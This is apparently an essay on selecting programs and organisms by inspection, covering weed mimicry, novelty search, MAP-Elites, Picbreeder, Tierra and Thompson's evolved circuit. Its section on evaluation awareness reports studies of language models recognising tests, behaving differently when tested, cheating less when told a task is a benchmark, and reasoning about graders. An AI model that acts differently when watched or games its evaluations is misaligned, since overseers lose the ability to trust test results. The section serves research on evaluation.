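Farmers have selected plants by inspection for thousands of years. When they pull up the weeds they recognize, the weeds that look most like the crop survive to set seed. Biologists call the result *Vavilovian mimicry*, after the Russian plant geneticist Nikolai Vavilov.

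A well-known case comes from rice paddies, where barnyard grasses are the most common weeds, according to *Genomic insights into the evolution of Echinochloa species*. One of them, *Echinochloa oryzoides*, closely resembles rice, and generations of weeding have increased the resemblance. The review *Weed genomics* lists hand-weeding, herbicides and tillage among the control measures that weeds have escaped.

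The inspector can also be a machine. Winnowing machines separate seeds by how far they travel when thrown. False flax, a weed of flax fields, evolved seeds that travel as far as flax seeds do, so the machine can hardly separate the two.

Rye began as a weed in wheat fields, and selection by farmers gave it larger seeds and stems that held on to their grain. Farmers wanted these properties in a crop, so rye became a crop itself. Selection by inspection can therefore produce a useful result, rather than an imitation of one, if the inspected property is the one that matters.

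The parallel with Ofria's organisms is only partial. A weed that resembles rice shows how inspection separates appearance from the quality the inspector cares about, but it resembles rice all the time, whereas Ofria's organisms changed their behavior during a test.

### Evaluation awareness in AI models

Language models can often recognize when someone is testing them, an ability known as *evaluation awareness*. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. A model's score was the chance that it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. Needham and colleagues (2025) had found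 scores of up to 0.83 on a different set of records.

These scores measure what models can do when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, as long as the models answer honestly.

Other studies count how often a model writes, without being asked, that it may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite two results from 2025. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, found such remarks in up to a third of runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. But the rate depends heavily on the test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an "extremely low" rate in its own test environments, but treats this as a lower bound because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

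In November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar real coding sessions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases and in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones.

Anthropic also looks for awareness of being tested in a model's internal states. The forum writer cheema (2026) quotes the company's figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The internal states linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how large the effect on behavior was, or in which direction.

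If testing had selected for concealment, models would behave better in tests than in use, and the cause would be that developers had rejected models that behaved badly in tests. How often models recognize that they are being tested establishes neither the difference nor its cause, and the evidence on behavior is mixed. All six OpenAI models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their success seems to have depended on what they thought the test was measuring. They succeeded in 61.3 percent of attempts when they inferred the aim correctly, and in 22.8 percent when they thought they should be resisting malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real sessions, but concealment would produce a gap in the opposite direction.

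Other studies find small effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one in which only five of 25 models complied noticeably more or less depending on whether they seemed to be observed, and another in which models' stated awareness of being tested had a limited effect on their behavior. Anthropic writes that Claude Opus 4.8's awareness of tests and attention to grading appeared to have "only modest behavioral effects".

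Two results do suggest that some models behave worse when they are less aware of being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* notes that when Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. The forum writer peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs on one task, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days.

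Even if these two results hold up, they don't show how the difference in behavior between testing and use arose. A model that gets better at understanding text will probably also get better at noticing artificial scenarios, whether or not anyone rejects models for bad behavior. Ordinary training may contribute too, because it consists largely of graded tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that reasoning about tests and graders increased over successive versions in OpenAI's o3 line. A separate study cited by Li and colleagues reports that such reasoning emerged in o3 from capabilities training alone.

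To separate these causes, researchers would need a control group like the unselected line of Holsteins that revealed the effects of breeding for milk. They could train two groups of models in the same way from the same starting point, but in only one group reject the models that misbehave in tests. If the rejections select for concealment, the models in that group should behave better in tests than in use, and by a wider margin than those in the other group.

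## Selecting for novelty, diversity or human preference

A score with no exploits can still fail if it measures how close a program has come to the goal, because selecting by that score may discard programs whose descendants would have reached it. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) illustrates this with the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To escape, they must first push their fingers further in. An evaluator that scored each move by how far it pulled the fingers apart would reject this necessary first step.

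Lehman and Stanley call a problem *deceptive* if selecting for the score is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time. One remedy is to reward intermediate steps, as Avida did, but the designer then has to guess what they are. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the difficulty grows as goals become more ambitious, because closeness to a distant goal is a poor guide to the first steps towards it. Several methods therefore ignore closeness to the goal and select programs because they are new, are the best of their kind, or appeal to somebody.

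### Novelty search

*Novelty search* scores a program by how much its behavior differs from what the run has already produced:

1. The evaluator runs each program and describes its behavior in a few numbers. For a robot in a maze, these can be the coordinates of the place where it stops.
2. It measures the distance from this behavior to those of the rest of the population and of an archive, which holds earlier programs that were novel when they appeared.
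3. The program's score is its average distance to its k nearest neighbors, (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ)/k. The designer chooses k.
4. Programs that score above a threshold join the archive, the highest scorers become parents, and the cycle repeats.

The evaluator also checks whether any program has reached the goal, so that the run can stop, but this check doesn't affect which programs reproduce.

Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0) and the goal is at (11, 0), just behind a wall. Earlier robots stopped at (0, 0), (8, 0) and (10, 0). Two new robots arrive, and k is 2.

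| Robot | Stops at | Distance to the goal | Distances to its two nearest neighbors | Novelty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | (9, 0) | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Q | (4, 3) | 7.6 | 5 and 5 | 5 |

A distance score picks robot P, which has driven up to the wall like others before it, whereas novelty search picks robot Q, which has left the corridor and may be on a route around the wall. If several of Q's descendants stop near (4, 3), novelty there falls, and selection starts to favor robots that stop elsewhere.

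### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley compared the two scores on simulated robots that could sense walls and the direction of the goal. Small neural networks controlled the robots. The evolutionary method, NEAT, starts with very simple networks and adds parts over the generations. Lehman and Stanley used the same settings for both scores, and chose parents at random in a third set of runs. Each run could test up to 250,000 networks.

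| Selection by | Medium maze, runs solved | Hard maze, runs solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Nothing (random parents) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

(A later passage of the paper gives 4 instead of 3 for the distance score in the hard maze, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) In the medium maze, novelty search needed an average of 18,274 tests, about a third of the 56,334 needed with the distance score.

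The hard maze has dead ends that lead towards the goal. A robot that drives into one stops at a short straight-line distance from the goal, so it scores higher than a robot that has covered the first part of the real route but is still far away. Selection on distance therefore fills the population with robots stuck in dead ends and removes those that have started on the route. It did no better than random selection in this maze. Novelty search gives a robot little credit for stopping in a dead end once a few others have stopped there.

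Lehman and Stanley designed the maze to be deceptive, so the result is evidence that a distance score can fail this badly, but not that it often does. Their second task, making a simulated two-legged robot walk, is a fairer test because it is a standard problem. Over 50 runs, the robots evolved for novelty walked 4.0 meters on average, and the best walked 13.7 meters. The robots evolved for distance averaged 2.9 meters, and the best walked 6.8 meters. Falling forward as far as possible is a quick way to gain distance, but it doesn't lead to walking.

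They also varied the description of behavior in the hard maze. Results did not change significantly when they recorded the robot's position 200 times, which gives 400 numbers, or in most versions that recorded only which square of a coarse grid the robot stopped in. Novelty search solved the maze consistently even with a grid of four squares. But when they described behavior by the robot's distance from the goal, it solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. That description treats all points on a circle around the goal as the same behavior, so a robot in a dead end can make a robot on the real route, at the same distance from the goal, count as less novel.

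### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search doesn't reward programs for doing anything well. *Quality-diversity* methods look for many different programs that are each good of their kind. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) fully describes the best-known one, MAP-Elites. The designer chooses a score and a few features, then divides each feature into ranges to form a grid. Each cell keeps only the best-scoring program found so far whose features fall within its ranges.

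For example, a designer who wants fast robots might use height and weight as the features. After a few random robots, the grid holds these speeds:

| | Light | Heavy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 5 | 2 |
| Tall | empty | 3 |

In each step, the computer picks a random occupied cell, makes a changed copy of the robot in it, and tests the copy.

- It picks the tall, heavy robot. The child is tall and light and has a speed of only 1, but its cell is empty, so it stays.
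- It picks this slow robot. The child is short and light and has a speed of 6, so it replaces the robot with a speed of 5.
- It picks the new robot. The child is short and heavy and has a speed of 1. The robot already in that cell has a speed of 2, so the computer discards the child.

The current fastest robot descends from the slowest one. Selection for speed alone would probably have eliminated that slow robot before it reproduced. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive protects such ancestors in a similar way by letting weak programs reproduce too.

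Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on neural networks evolved to detect whether an eight-pixel image has an object in both its left and right halves. They sorted the networks into a 512 × 512 grid by total connection cost and by how far each network divides into separate modules. Over 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites filled more cells, and with better networks, than ordinary evolution, random sampling and an earlier quality-diversity method. It also found the best single network, even though ordinary evolution selected only for performance. The lineages of four good networks had passed through many distant parts of the grid. Mouret and Clune call their data preliminary and planned to redo all the experiments.

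A grid also helps a designer who can't decide how much weight to give a preference. Cheney and colleagues had wanted their soft robots to use more of a stiff, bone-like material, but the robots that evolved rarely did. A bonus for bone might have produced robots with far too much of it. If the amount of bone is one dimension of the grid, the designer gets the fastest robot found at each level and can choose among them afterwards.

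The method is now common in systems where language models write the programs. *MadEvolve* (2026), which evolves algorithms for cosmology, describes archives of this kind as a core component of such systems, including AlphaEvolve.

### Selection by people

In *interactive evolution*, a person looks at what the programs produce and picks the parents. Richard Dawkins popularized the idea in the 1980s with Biomorphs, a program for breeding simple drawings. The method suits goals that people recognize but can't write down, such as an attractive picture. Its main drawback is that the person gets bored. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) cites a normal limit of 10 to 20 generations for one person.

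Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2007, got around this limit by letting people continue each other's work. Each image comes from a small network of mathematical functions that takes a point's coordinates and returns its brightness. A user picks favorites from a set of images, and the computer breeds a new set from them. After some generations the user publishes an image, which anyone can then use as a starting point.

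By August 2010 the site had more than 7,500 images. The last user to work on a published image had evolved it for about 20 generations, bringing the total, including its ancestors' generations, to about 151. Only 2 percent of the 763 top-rated images had taken 20 generations or fewer. Most top-rated images came from parents that were not top-rated, so a site that let only its most popular images reproduce would have lost many of them.

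Users found faces, animals, planets and cars, often without looking for them. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of a user whose image of an egg mutates into something like a teapot, and who then starts selecting for a teapot. One of the best-known images, the Skull, appeared after 74 generations. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a donut and a dish.

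Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether evolution could reproduce each of six Picbreeder images by selecting networks for similarity to it. They used the site's own algorithm, with a population ten times as large as a Picbreeder user's and up to 30,000 generations per run.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that succeeded, of 20 | Average generations when successful |
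| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

Woolley and Stanley answer the objection that the similarity score was crude by arguing that a better one would make things worse. The Skull's ancestors look nothing like a skull, so an accurate score would rate them even lower. In slides from a 2014 workshop, Stanley makes the general claim that stepping stones "almost never resemble the final product".

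The comparison makes the users look more successful than they were, however. At 15 images per generation, the line that led to the Skull contains only about 1,100 images, while each failed run scored 4.5 million. But nobody had asked the users for a skull. Woolley and Stanley chose it afterwards from everything on the site, where users had by then gone through more than 140,000 generations, or about 2 million images. The experiment shows that similarity to a target is a bad guide for evolving these pictures, but not that people could have produced a particular picture on request. Woolley and Stanley write that evolving the Skull again from scratch would be virtually impossible even for a person, and that users who arrive with a specific image in mind often find the site frustrating.

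People can also judge only what they see. The crescents from Woolley and Stanley's runs look like the original, but the networks that generate them use about 20 functions where the original uses 7. This matters for later evolution. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* describes how the internal structure of Picbreeder's networks lets mutations change an image in ways that people find meaningful. Someone comparing two identical pictures can't tell which network has the better structure, just as someone judging a program by its display can't tell how well its code is structured.

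Picbreeder did not escape boredom entirely either. Most visitors only looked, and a single user published over 2,500 of the images, so the collection reflects the taste of a few people more than its size suggests. The total number of generations behind an image had almost no correlation with its rating (0.088). In *Boosting Interactive Evolution using Human Computation Markets*, Lehman and Miikkulainen tried paying people online to make the selections, which makes money the limit instead of boredom.

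### Language models as judges of interest

A language model doesn't get bored, and its training data includes a great deal of what people have written about what interests them, so *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses one to choose training tasks for a learning agent. Choosing tasks at random wastes time on impossible ones. Choosing tasks on which the agent is making progress leaves many dull variations of what it can already do. OMNI picks learnable tasks that the model also rates as interesting, and its agents did better than those trained with either of the other methods.

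*Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) applies the idea to evolution, replacing the human judges of interactive evolution with models. It describes this as a move from "computable metrics" to "describable qualities". The wording of the description then largely determines what is selected, as a scoring formula did before. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), for example, has a model decide whether new code is meaningfully different from existing code. The prompt tells the model to ignore renamed variables but to count changed numerical settings if they could affect performance. A program that differs from its parent in only one such setting can therefore pass as novel.

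A prompt can also bring back the goal that a method was meant to avoid. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeats Picbreeder but replaces the users with models that take images as input. Each model evolves images for 20 generations and then publishes one for others to build on. The models are prompted to evolve images that "resemble familiar real-world objects". Picbreeder's users could follow whatever appealed to them, including abstract patterns, which is partly how they reached the Skull.

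Researchers can measure how well a model's judgments of what is interesting match people's. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, did this for Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. Mathlib's contributors single out theorems by marking the main results of each file, keeping lists of notable theorems and referring to some theorems by name. Gangloff asked a language model to rate how significant mathematicians would consider each theorem. He also fitted a simple formula to measurable features, such as the length of the statement and the depth of the chain of results behind the proof. The table gives the probability that each method ranks a singled-out theorem above another theorem from the same subfield. Guessing gives 0.5.

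| Ranking by | Main results of a file | Theorems on lists | Named theorems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depth of the chain of results alone | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| All the features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model, shown only the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and language model together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

When the model could also read the proof, it tied with the features on main results and named theorems and did better on the lists. Gangloff attributes this lead to the model's knowledge of the canon, the results that people teach and survey as landmarks. That knowledge is probably least useful in an evolutionary system, because a newly evolved result isn't in any canon.

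The study supports using a single judge for many people. One set of weights on the features kept between 91 and 99 percent of the predictive signal for all three ways of singling out theorems, and individual authors' tastes had a real but comparatively small effect. But Gangloff tested the judge on theorems that people had written and chosen to include. If the judge's ratings decided which theorems reproduced, selection would favor whatever it overrates, as with the model judges of code described earlier.

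### Who specifies what

With these methods, the designer no longer has to say which early steps lead to the goal, but still makes other choices that influence the result just as much. In novelty search, the main one is how to describe behavior. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) notes that designers usually do this by hand, using what they already know about the task. *Agent Spaces* (2021) objects that the exploration, the diversity and the final reward therefore "all rely on the beliefs of the practitioner". The maze results support this, since one poor description cut the number of successful runs from 39 out of 40 to 11.

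The choice of grid in MAP-Elites has similar effects. If height had been one of the grid's features, Sims's creatures that evolved into towers and fell over would have taken over the cells for tall creatures, but the cells for short ones would still have held walkers. With weight and number of joints as the features, falling towers might have appeared all over the grid. A designer who had thought of height as a problem could also have fixed the score. Where language models write the variants, the choice of model matters too. *DEI* (2026) argues that each model favors certain kinds of program because of its training, and proposes using several to cover more of the grid.

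Novelty is also a weak guide when there are too many ways to be new. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could drive off into empty space. Robots could then stop somewhere new without learning anything about the maze, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) reports relatively poor results for novelty search on one task when the description of behavior grew to four unrelated features, and attributes them to the larger space. The success with 400 numbers in the closed maze suggests that the length of the description doesn't by itself determine whether novelty search works. In that maze, the walls left robots few simple ways to do something new other than learning to get around them.

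The computing time MAP-Elites needs is easier to calculate. With ten ranges per feature, two features make 100 cells and six make a million. At one second per test, filling a million cells would take more than 11 days, even if every program landed in a different cell. In *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) say the method's drawback is the large number of tests it needs, and they propose a version that needs fewer.

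Lehman and Stanley anticipate much of this. They write that novelty search is no panacea and that readers should not conclude it is "better" than selection on a goal. They also point out that the distance score succeeded in only 2 of 100 runs in the open maze, so novelty search's failure there is no argument for returning to that score. They suggest shrinking the search space by letting only programs that meet some minimum condition reproduce, and using an ordinary score to refine what novelty search finds. Woolley and Stanley later combined novelty search with interactive evolution, so that a person picks what looks interesting and the computer searches for new variations on it.

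Their strongest point is that a description of behavior can be much cruder than a score. Someone can divide the maze into four squares without knowing where the dead ends are, but a distance score works only if getting closer is the right thing to do at every stage. Novelty search is supposed to help many steps later, so a lack of quick gains isn't evidence against it. *TurboEvolve* (2026), for example, found that the most novel programs a language model wrote did not consistently improve the score in the same step.

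Some advocates go further and question whether evolution should have a target at all. Woolley and Stanley suggest judging a method by the range of interesting things it finds, as one might judge nature. But what counts as interesting depends on the observer. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) illustrates this with a stream of new aircraft designs, from which an engineering student could learn but a mouse could not. Lehman and Stanley likewise concede that a robot stopping in yet another corner of the maze is new but not interesting. So this approach still needs a judge of what is interesting, and it is of little use to someone who needs a specific program, such as a brake controller.

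A designer who uses novelty search to solve a particular problem specifies the goal in the final check instead of the score. This helps because a program that exploits the check doesn't gain descendants by doing so. But the designer still keeps the first program that passes. Novelty search tested about 35,000 networks on average before it solved the hard maze, and a search through that many deliberately varied programs could easily find one that passes by exploiting a flaw in the check.

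## Taking evolved programs out of the environment for use

After a program does well in its environment, someone still has to take it out, check it and put it to work. Thomas Ray, who built Tierra, wanted people to choose the program's purpose at this stage too. They would let digital organisms evolve without a goal, look through the results and *harvest* whatever they could use.

### Ray's plan

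In 1995, Ray proposed an internet version of Tierra as a "biodiversity reserve" for digital organisms. Volunteers would run it in the background, using idle processor time. Organisms could send messages and copies of themselves to other machines in the reserve. In *Provoking a Spontaneous Complexity Increase*, Ray (1996) hoped to recruit thousands of volunteers.

The plan had seven steps:

1. Natural selection does most of the work, and nobody steers it.
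2. "Digital naturalists" observe the organisms and publish descriptions of them, as biologists do in a rainforest.
3. When a naturalist notices a process with a possible use, people capture some of the organisms and study them in a laboratory.
4. Breeders select for the useful process and against unruly behavior. They may also insert code written by hand or taken from other organisms.
5. The breeders neuter the organisms so that they can't multiply on a customer's machine, and customers run them without mutation. Evolution then stops.
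6. Programmers may translate the code from the language of Tierra's emulated computer into that of a real one, which makes it faster.
7. A company sells the result, while the wild organisms stay free for anyone to study.

Neutering has to come before translation. Translation removes the protection of the emulated computer, so a translated organism that could still copy itself might spread like a virus.

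Not every organism would need all the steps. Ray (1997), in *Reaping the Harvest*, notes that people use some natural products essentially in their wild form. For the most advanced software, he relied on breeding, which he compared to deriving cabbage, broccoli and kale from one wild plant. Ray (1995), in *Digital husbandry*, calls breeding the most fanciful of his techniques.

### Finding a use afterwards

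Ray argues that people could not have specified most of what they take from nature, such as rice, corn, silk moths and penicillin mold. Nobody would have thought of these organisms without encountering them, and people found uses for them only after they had evolved.

A complete description wouldn't have helped either. Breeders can turn poor wild corn into high-yield corn, but they can't breed algae into corn, because they don't know the steps in between. Ray imagines biologists who land on another planet just before complex life appears there, carrying full descriptions of rice, corn and pigs. The biologists probably couldn't speed up the evolution of any of these species, and trying would probably slow the growth of diversity. Likewise, if silk moths had never existed, trying to guide some other creature towards making silk would be futile. He thinks it's better to survey what has already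 evolved. Picbreeder's users later found their best images in much the same way.

The argument explains why a designer might not want to set a goal, but it doesn't show that an unguided system will produce anything useful. Natural products are useful when an organism's needs overlap with people's. A rice plant stores starch to feed its seedlings, and starch also feeds people. Organisms in the reserve would need processor time, memory and a way to get around the network, so Ray expected the first products to be programs that act on their own across networks. He thought robot control and voice or image recognition were much less likely, because the organisms would never receive the necessary data.

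He also ruled out accounting software and anything else that needs precise calculation. Evolution would suit fuzzier problems, such as pattern recognition. His example is raising a puppy as a guard dog. The owner can't verify the puppy's genes or brain wiring, but can see whether it learns to bark at strangers and be friendly to the family. In the same way, Ray writes, people would have to verify an evolved program's performance but not its code.

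These limits leave few kinds of programs to take out of the reserve for use. Evolution is the wrong method for producing precise software, and the reserve lacks the data for most recognition tasks.

### What network Tierra produced

The organism that started network Tierra had ten parallel threads of execution, which Ray called cells. Two copied the organism's code. The other eight compared conditions on different machines and recommended where to send the offspring. The project's first milestone was for both types of cell to survive natural selection, and the second was for new types to evolve.

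At first, evolution removed the sensing cells. In early tests, more than 90 percent of migrating organisms were lost on the way to another machine, so selection favored organisms that did not migrate. Ray's group fixed the migration problem and ran tests on about 140 machines in Japan, the United States and Europe in the winter of 1996–97. In these tests, organisms that sent their offspring to random machines beat those that compared machines first. One reason was a programming error that let organisms see only about the first 15 machines on the list. After the group corrected the error in late 1997, the sensing cells survived prolonged evolution for the first time.

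In *Evolution of Complexity*, Ray reports the second milestone, in which the sensing cells split into two groups with different tasks, raising the number of cell types from two to three. He presents this as the first sign that network Tierra could produce the kind of complexity he was looking for.

However, all three types of cell still served only to find processor time and reproduce, so there was nothing for people to take out and use. The organisms' most useful skill was choosing a machine with time to spare, and for most of the project a random choice had worked better. Google's evolved scheduling rule does a similar job, but its designers scored it by how much capacity it saved, whereas a good choice in Tierra counted only if it led to more offspring.

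Observing the evolved programs, the second step of the plan, was also harder than observing organisms in a rainforest. Ray writes that evolved machine code is much more difficult to understand than code written by people, and that parallel threads add to the difficulty. His group had to build tools to find out whether two threads were doing different jobs, and the tools could automate only part of the analysis.

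In a full-scale test in August 1997, Tierra also overloaded slower network connections and accounted for up to half of all traffic into and out of some sites. Some users had already asked the group to remove it from their machines. A reserve run by thousands of volunteers would have required solving the traffic problem first.

Ray became less confident over time. In 1995 he argued that computers should be a better medium for evolution than carbon chemistry, which he called lousy at processing information. By 1998, in *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation*, he conceded that the digital medium might be poorer and never able to support such rich evolution. In a later summary in *Evolution of Complexity*, he wrote that digital evolution has "a very limited record of accomplishments".

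### A circuit that depended on its chip

Even a program that does something useful may stop working when people move it out of the environment it evolved in. In Tierra, a parasite captured without its host can't reproduce, because it relies on the host's copy procedure. Dependence on other programs is fairly easy to find, since the program fails as soon as it is alone, but dependence on the hardware can be much harder to notice.

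Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip, which lets software change its connections and logic functions. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. It had 100 of the chip's cells and no clock. Each cell reacts within about 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds, so the circuit had to measure intervals about 200,000 times longer than a cell's delay.

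Each of the 50 circuits in the population was a string of 1,800 bits that set the cells' functions and connections. The evaluator loaded each string onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones at two frequencies, and scored the difference between the average output voltages for the two. Testing 50 circuits for five seconds each over 5,000 generations takes about two weeks. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit's output looked perfect.

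Thompson then looked for the cells that mattered. He fixed the output of one cell after another at a constant value and kept the change if performance didn't drop. Only 32 of the 100 cells were necessary. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well without them. One such cell was essential for reliable operation. Thompson suggests that these unconnected cells influenced their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

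When he loaded the circuit onto a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. Another circuit in the population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, centered on 31°C, but its output for the higher tone was unsteady at 43°C, as was its output for the lower tone at 23.5°C.

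Thompson scored his circuits on one chip in one laboratory, so a circuit could score well even if it would fail on other chips or in a cold room. He proposed testing every circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that relied on the quirks of one chip would then score badly on the others. The designer should still keep one more chip out of the process for a final check, because a circuit could evolve to suit only the chips it was tested on.

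Software can similarly depend on the version of a library, the order in which a computer lists its files or the speed of a particular processor. A routine that evolved to be fast on one chip may be slow on the next model, as its designers would expect. They would be less likely to expect the routine to give wrong answers, which can happen if it relies on one thread always finishing before another.

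### Removing what the program no longer needs

A harvested organism carries code it needed only to survive, such as its copy procedure. Deleting this code is risky, because evolution doesn't keep different functions in separate parts of a program. The Avida organism traced earlier, for example, used many of the same instructions for EQU and for simpler functions. It may be safer to leave the code in place and have the translator replace every instruction that creates offspring with one that does nothing. The program then needs retesting, because other parts may have used the results of those instructions.

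In AlphaEvolve and similar systems, the surrounding software, not the program itself, does the copying, so a program stops evolving when someone takes it out of the database. It can still contain leftovers from the search. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues examined 121 runs of four systems in which language models write the variants. On mathematical tasks, the best program was typically 1.33 times as long as the starting program and had 1.70 times as many numerical constants. On programming-contest problems, programs stayed about the same size. About 30 percent of the lines added during the searches were exact copies of lines deleted earlier.

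This growth is modest, and much of it may be useful. The additional constants are the most suspect, because a search can tune them to the particular tests it uses. Changing numerical settings was also the most common kind of edit in these runs.

Pelleriti and colleagues' software can remove parts of a program and score it again, much as Thompson did with his cells. But Thompson found that fixing certain cells in one corner of the circuit individually reduced performance by too little to measure, while fixing all of them made a noticeable difference. Suppose the evaluator can't detect a loss of less than half a percent, and ten parts each contribute 0.4 percent. Someone who removes them one at a time will see no change at any step but end up with a program 4 percent worse. Comparing each version with the original, not just the previous one, reveals the loss.

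The tests also determine which parts of a program look unnecessary. If no test uses an empty file, the code that handles empty files appears to do nothing. GenProg's patches removed working features because no test covered them.

### Ways of checking

Designers can test a harvested program under new conditions, cut it down, read it, or prove something about it. Each method leaves something out.

| Check | Examples from 2025 and 2026 | What it can miss |
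| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance tests on new cases | Google's scheduling rule, contest programs | Conditions nobody tried |
| Cutting the program down | Research on how evolved programs work | Parts needed only in untested cases |
| Reading by people | The scheduling rule, an attention routine | Errors in long or unfamiliar code |
| Formal proof | An arithmetic circuit, a matrix-multiplication method | Anything outside the property proved |

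Performance tests are the most common, and they often show that a program is worse than its score suggested. Pelleriti and colleagues used the contest's private tests to rescore the best programs from 30 pairs of runs and contest problems. Two of the four systems had overfitted to the public tests on at least 30 percent of their problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve both improved their public scores, but on the private tests OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610. Google's researchers had a milder version of this problem with *probes*, small classifiers applied to a language model's internal states. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that, in the final tests, probes evolved with AlphaEvolve improved on the starting program by less than their search scores had suggested.

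The evaluator was fairly realistic for the programs that Google put into service. According to VentureBeat, it tested the scheduling rule in a simulator built from the data centers' past workloads, and timed low-level routines on the actual chips with realistic input sizes. But Thompson's circuit also evolved on real hardware, so realism isn't enough unless the test conditions vary as much as conditions will in use.

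Customers of the cloud version have to arrange such checks themselves. InfoQ (2026) describes the workflow: supply a starting program, write the scoring function, run the search and deploy the result. The evaluator runs on the customer's own machines, which keeps their code private. But if the customer deploys the result straight after the search, the last check on the program is the scoring function that selected it.

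Reading evolved programs is much more practical than it was for Ray, because language models write ordinary source code. Beyer (2026), announcing the cloud service's general release, describes its output as human-readable. Google DeepMind (2025) lists readability among the advantages of the scheduling rule, since engineers can debug readable code and predict what it will do. In Pelleriti and colleagues' runs, a reviewer could also read every change that led to the best program, because it was typically only four to six generations from the starting program.

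Readability helps less, though, when a design is counterintuitive, because readers can't rely much on their sense of what looks right. Google DeepMind (2026) quotes its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, calling one evolved circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that the company built it into its next generation of chips.

Proof doesn't depend on that sense. An evolved change to an arithmetic circuit had to pass formal verification, which in such cases shows that the new circuit gives the same output as the old one for every input. Two 32-bit inputs have about 18 billion billion combinations, which would take 585 years to test at a billion per second, so the verification software has to analyze the logic instead. This shows that the logic is right, but a chip can do things its logic diagram doesn't describe, as Thompson's circuit did. When Thompson and a colleague later simulated the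 circuit, the simulation never reproduced its behavior.

For some mathematical programs, a few random tests are nearly as good as a proof. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) suggests checking an evolved matrix-multiplication method by running it on random matrices and comparing the results with those of the standard method. Each entry of the product is a sum of terms that multiply two numbers, so a wrong method's error is a polynomial of degree 2 that is not always zero. If each number is chosen at random from a million possible values, such a polynomial equals zero with a probability of at most two in a million. A wrong method would therefore pass two tests with a probability of at most 1 in 250 billion. This works only with exact arithmetic and a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications. An ordinary program can contain a branch that runs on only one input, and random tests would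 almost never reach it.

Designers can also run the check before a program reproduces. When researchers used AlphaEvolve to speed up code for computing on encrypted data, the system returned a program to its database only if it was correct and top-ranked, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). The final program then needs a separate check.

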